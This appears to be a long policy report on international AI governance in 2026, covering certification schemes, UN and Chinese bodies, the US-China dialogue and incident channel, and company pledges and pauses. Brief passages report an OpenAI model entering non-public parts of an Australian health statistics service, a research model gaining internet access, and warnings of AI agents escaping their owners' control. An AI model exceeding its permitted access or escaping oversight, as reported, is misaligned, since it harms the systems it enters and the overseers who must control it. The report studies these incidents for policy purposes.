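3. The organization audits the government, looking at whether it enforces the law as well as what the law says.
4. Members ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

The suggested licensing threshold is the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training altogether, so the club would allow, under supervision, much of the training that the core would stop.

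Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually harms the punisher too, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues would make applying the trade bans a condition of certification, so a member that didn't apply them would risk losing its own certificate. They admit that if a large market left, others might drop the bans too.

Trager and colleagues also want to protect trade secrets. American regulators would inspect American laboratories, so foreign inspectors would not enter them. But writing good standards may require secret knowledge. Suppose a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute. The club would need to know this to set its threshold, but the company's government would not want rivals on the club's board to find out.

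The threat of exclusion works only if the club is large enough. Suppose a hypothetical country makes $100 billion a year from AI exports and would have to spend $20 billion a year to meet the club's standards. If club members buy 10% of those exports, the country loses $10 billion a year by staying out, so it stays out. If they buy 60%, it loses $60 billion and has good reason to join. The founders therefore need large combined markets, and each large economy that joins makes refusal more expensive for the next. But a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would be unlikely to give that up to keep $60 billion a year in exports.

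Software is also harder to stop at a border than chips. Anyone can download an openly published model, and a finished product may carry no trace of the AI that helped design it.

A more serious gap is that the scheme leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expected progress on military arms control to be slower. In Intelligence Rising, governments often tried to nationalise their companies as RTAI approached. If a real government took over a company for military purposes, the company's work could fall outside the scheme just as it became most dangerous.

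In 2023 Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit. The organization remains a proposal, and the shared standards it would need are still missing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms, but with very different kinds of rules. Of the 17 that define which models they regulate, 15 use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. Two governments may read the same description differently without noticing. They can agree to change a numerical threshold, such as one set in FLOP, but that kind of threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

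### A body for every country

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He has since called for a global framework within a year. Supporters of a universal body can point out that a core or a club would decide how much risk to take for billions of people who would share the damage.

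Some early proposals went much further than the UN has. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called for a highly institutionalized organization that could make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. It predicted that states would cooperate sincerely, because none could escape the changes AI would bring. The behaviour of the two leading states since then has given little support to that prediction.

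The UN has had more success with principles. UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes strong opposition from Russia, Iran and other countries, which wanted states to keep the key role in AI governance. All UNESCO members adopted the text anyway, but the United States was only an observer at the time. The paper also found that in forums with restricted membership, a state's involvement varied with its economic status and its interest in the subject. These factors did not appear to limit participation in forums open to all states.

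Unanimous consent is hard to get even when each country is very likely to agree. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 14%. For two countries, it would be 98%. The General Assembly avoids this problem by voting, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A universal body would therefore depend on those two governments to enforce limits on them, just as a smaller core would.

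### Four jobs for international institutions

Governments do not have to choose one design for everything. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separate the work into four jobs and imagine an institution for each. (Several of the authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such institutions might regulate.)

- *Scientific consensus:* A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to assess what AI can do, how dangerous it is and what might help. The science is thin, and governments might try to influence the findings.
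- *Standards:* An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety rules, help countries to adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. International standards usually take a long time to write, and AI would keep changing in the meantime.
- *Access to benefits:* A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop AI for countries that cannot afford to, somewhat as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. It might also spread dangerous capabilities.
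- *Joint safety research:* An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computers and access to advanced models. Companies might refuse the access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most needed.

Governments have since made the most progress on the tasks that require the least of frontier developers. The UN's scientific panel closely resembles the proposed commission, and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has taken on part of the collaborative's work. Neither has power over a company training a dangerous model.

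Which countries should take part probably depends on the task. People in many countries are more likely to trust a scientific report if their own scientists helped to write it. But Ho and colleagues warn that broad political representation could make it harder to reach consensus in such an unsettled field. For urgent dangers, they suggest that a small group of frontier states, or of allies with relevant expertise, might set the first standards. However, countries left out at the start may be harder to recruit later.

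### What older institutions can lend

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is a popular model for an international AI agency. AI chips resemble uranium in that inspectors can track both as physical goods. The IAEA reserves board seats for whichever countries are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. An AI agency could copy this rule to keep the United States and China involved while leaving room for newcomers.

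Nuclear inspections do not transfer well to AI. Trager and colleagues point out that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty check only countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would most need to check the countries leading in AI. The five permanent members of the Security Council also share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else, but their interests in AI diverge. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects other objections, including that private companies play a leading part in AI and that governments have no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

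The certification scheme borrows more from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits governments' oversight of their airlines and airports. The organization cannot ground aircraft itself, but the United States can ban airlines from a country that does not meet the organization's standards, and China and the European Union have similar policies. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when the organization was founded, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the decline.

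The method would protect countries less well from AI. A badly maintained aeroplane endangers the countries it flies to, so they can remove most of the danger by closing their airports to it. But an AI agent that has escaped its owner's control, or a virus designed with AI, can enter a country without permission. A trade ban would give a careless country a reason to improve, but it would not protect anyone until that country did.

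The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change offers a template for assessing the science of AI risk. Scientists from many countries review the research, and governments go through the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject it later. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. There is no comparable body of research on AI's most serious dangers, and companies hold much of the best evidence. A full climate assessment also takes years, and an AI assessment that took as long would cover mostly obsolete models. The UN's AI panel would do better to keep the broad membership but publish short reports quickly, as it did after the incidents of summer 2026.

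Governments can share equipment too expensive for most of them to build alone, as they do at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A similar arrangement would suit joint safety research. But physicists at CERN study particles that nobody is racing to sell or turn into weapons. A joint project to build the most advanced AI would end the race only if its members closed their own projects, a sacrifice CERN's members never had to make.

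### What countries without frontier developers want

Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, says developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance and the existing system is fragmented. WAICO is China's response, though it adds another institution to that system. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

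WAICO's priorities differ from those of most Western-led bodies. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report by Sun and Zhou (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, lists three: helping developing countries build their own AI skills, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. Members may cooperate with anyone else and, according to the report, joining will not unnecessarily limit their AI development.

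That promise makes WAICO easy to join but of little use for stopping a dangerous training run. The benefits so far are also modest. China has pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If these places were split evenly among WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year.

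Still, the organization fills a gap. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 international AI agreements and institutions shortly before the signing. (Four of the five authors are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.) They scored each from 0 to 2 on its emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. WAICO's proposed design and the UN bodies scored 2. Six of the eight Western-led or like-minded bodies scored 0, and the other two scored 1. Unlike WAICO, some of the Western-led bodies, such as the G7's AI process, also expect members to share certain political values.

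Their overall index is less convincing. It adds up an institution's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. An institution that cared equally about development and safety would score in the middle, as if it had no strong commitment to either. But people can have good reason to want both. A farmer in Ethiopia who wants an AI adviser in her own language has as much reason as anyone to want protection from an engineered disease.

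Developing countries also want different things. Guey and colleagues placed the African Union's AI strategy close to WAICO, but put the guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian nations, exactly between the Chinese and Western approaches. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia, India and several Central Asian states, have called for AI rules that respect national sovereignty and balance development with security, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. A government that holds this view might accept help with safety tests but resist foreign inspectors.

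These countries have bargaining power even though they lack frontier developers. The Netherlands and Japan have joined the United States in restricting sales of chip-making equipment to China, and the restrictions would be much weaker without them. Countries that host data centres can admit or refuse inspectors. Any country with cheap electricity could host a company that wanted to escape the rules, and would expect compensation for turning it away.

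A treaty could compensate countries partly with AI services, as Plan A would, and partly with practical help. Trager and colleagues suggest that their organization could inspect companies for governments that cannot afford a regulator of their own. In aviation, for example, after Kyrgyzstan had trouble with an audit in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Such help makes a standard less like a barrier that rich countries have put up against poor ones.

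Whether including more countries slows an agreement depends on when they join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the delay need not be long. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then pressed for firmer promises of disarmament talks and access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, less than a year after the drafts. It has lasted more than half a century, and almost every country eventually joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea left and built nuclear weapons.

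The treaty's most persistent critics object that it let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. The MIRI draft would partly avoid this problem because the United States and China would also have to stop, but they would still control the council and could decide when the halt ended. Reserving some council seats for other countries from the start would sacrifice a little speed but give governments without frontier developers a better reason to let inspectors count their chips.

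## What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents, but not to limit AI development. No other international agreement capped how capable AI systems could become. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, since it requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks, but it does not limit the models' capabilities.

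It helps to ask what would count as breaking each commitment. A government can hardly break a statement that AI should stay under human control, because the statement requires no particular action. It can break a promise to meet or to send a warning, though the only penalty may be embarrassment. A binding limit forbids something specific, such as a training run above a certain size, and gives others a way to detect and punish a violation. The main commitments of the autumn were all statements or procedures:

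| Date in 2026 | Commitment | Who made it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | United States and China | Failing to meet |
| September | Channel for AI incidents | United States and China | Unclear, since neither has defined an incident |
| September | Accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six AI firms | Dropping the controls, with no legal penalty |
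| November | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies | Hard to say, since it has no deadlines or common risk limits |
| November | Human involvement in major military decisions | United States and China, according to the US Treasury Secretary | Starting a major operation without a human decision |

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Xiao and colleagues recount that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI. Officials from the two countries had met for an earlier dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the new American interest to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and still expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI.

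US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. President Xi then visited Washington for three days, and each government published its own account of the results.

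The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due "by November 2026". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed the same two results for China. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and the Chinese one still called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is trivial, but a limit on training would need wording that both governments would publish.

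The two governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue could not "be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A month later he wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) put it. Washington seems to want a way to handle accidents, while Beijing seems to want at least to be seen working towards common rules.

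The incident channel is the more practical of the two results, but so far it is mostly a plan. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody knew which incidents would trigger it. More than seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

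A case in Australia shows why those details matter. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a government health statistics service. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so a similar intrusion into a Chinese system might fall below the national-security threshold the Americans proposed. Even a serious incident would require two reports, one from the company to its own government and then one from that government to the other, and the channel covers only the second.

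### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had announced a date for the exchange due that month. By 5 December there was still no public sign that it had taken place as a separate meeting, and no list of participants or results had been published. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

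That conversation, on 19 November, lasted about an hour and also covered trade, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's official account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

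Bessent reported the most concrete result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than Xi and Biden's 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control, and Bessent did not explain what counts as a major operation or how either country would check the other. The promise also covers only the use of AI, not its development, so both countries could keep it while building superintelligence as fast as they liked.

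Competition continued that same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The United States had just signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries. China News Service reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the agreement, objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI. Bessent told his interviewer that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

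The dialogue still has some value. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Bessent has said that later talks could cover joint procedures for uncontrollable AI agents and for terrorists or criminals who gain cyber or biological weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Such procedures would directly address two of the main routes to catastrophe.

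Because Bessent handles both trade and AI, he could offer China trade concessions in return for restraint on AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Paris, the United Nations and a Chinese warning

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", which lets each company decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Most frontier developers work in the United States or China.

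The promise to give prompt alerts about serious incidents may matter more, because companies made it as well as governments. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept it, the company would make the first of the two reports that the US-China channel leaves out. But a Chinese company could not be expected to do the same under a text its government had not signed.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His call is not binding. China says it wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Trump had rejected global regulation four days before Guterres spoke. A year was long enough for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Washington and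 Moscow had already agreed on a draft, whereas Washington and Beijing have no common draft on AI.

China's clearest warning came that November in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory. It said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

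The essay is evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership may take loss of control seriously. If they do, the race looks to Beijing more like an assurance game than many American officials assume. But a journal essay does not commit the government to anything, and China had already promised to speed up AI legislation at home without offering to admit foreign inspectors. A more worried China would also need a willing partner. In the AI Futures Project game where the Chinese government was worried and the American government was not, China could not get a pause.

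### What AI companies asked for

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked it to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. A government could support developing the tools to slow this work without deciding to use them. The signatories signed as employees, so the letter did not commit their companies.

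Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September by calling for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* described the legislation he wanted. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

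The power to block training would make a developer's promise enforceable, because someone else could stop the training. The waiting period also matters because it would apply just when AI might begin to speed up its own development. If the American lead over China is six to nine months, as Dan Wang estimates, and Chinese companies did not slow down, one wait would use up between a fifth and a half of it. A few such waits would use up the rest. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks the loss would be smaller because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If he is right, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones.

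David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture", which Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*, has some merit. Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so a law requiring such access would be less of a burden to it than to a competitor. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would apply to Anthropic whenever the company had a much stronger model, which is when it would gain most from moving quickly.

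The support of rival chief executives is encouraging, but each can gladly accept a rule that binds everyone, and praising the idea commits them to nothing while no such rule exists. Companies in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate if the others do, would say the same things, so these statements alone cannot show whether the executives mean them.

Lawfare warned that companies would risk breaking American antitrust law if they agreed privately to slow down. Legislation largely avoids this problem, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a new law. Antitrust law is a poor excuse for doing nothing, though, because it does not stop any company from slowing down on its own.

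### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

These pauses show that a leading company can halt its most valuable work despite competition, without a law, a treaty or a matching pause by its rivals. They also show that a company may act on a warning before a disaster.

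They are much weaker evidence of whether a company would give up its position in the race. The September pause lasted 11 days, about 4% to 6% of a lead of six to nine months. OpenAI was responding to a particular fault and decided for itself when it had done enough to resume, which does not imply that it intended to slow down afterwards. No team in Intelligence Rising delayed when it had a finished system that it expected to bring victory over everyone else, but OpenAI had no such system.

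OpenAI's changes may matter more than the days it lost. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It must also review the evidence that a model is safe before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Under a treaty, developers would need similar equipment to obey an order to stop, but at present OpenAI decides whether to give that order.

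### How likely Plan A is

Plan A does not expect governments to adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the Plan A team gives it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world tries something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe. They date from July and come from people who want the plan to succeed. The September dialogue is a reason to raise the combined estimate slightly, while Trump's rejection of global rules is a reason to lower it.

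Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Scott Alexander expects monitoring devices to take one to two years to develop. If both are right, governments would have to begin serious work on the devices by the end of 2027 at the latest.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One of his proposals would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Like Amodei's plan, this approach depends on Congress. Ng notes that the Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, so the new Congress may be more willing to regulate, but Trump could still veto its bills.

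### Signs of a move from talk to commitment

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and have agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. The plan could simply repeat that AI should stay under human control. Several developments would mean more, roughly in order of how much they would cost:

- Both governments name the officials who run the incident channel, agree on what counts as an incident, and test the channel with a practice alert.
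- Each government requires its own developers to report serious incidents quickly enough for the channel to be useful.
- The dialogue becomes continuous. Kokotajlo compares what Plan A would need to the Second World War alliance between Washington and Moscow, in which staff were constantly in touch although neither side fully trusted the other.
- Both governments fund monitoring devices and let the other side's engineers test them.
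- The United States and China exchange counts of their AI chips and allow inspectors to check a few sites.
- Congress gives the government power to block a training run, and China adopts a rule that its own developers find equally costly.
- A government uses that power to delay a model that its developer wants to build, although no accident has forced it to act and a foreign rival might catch up.
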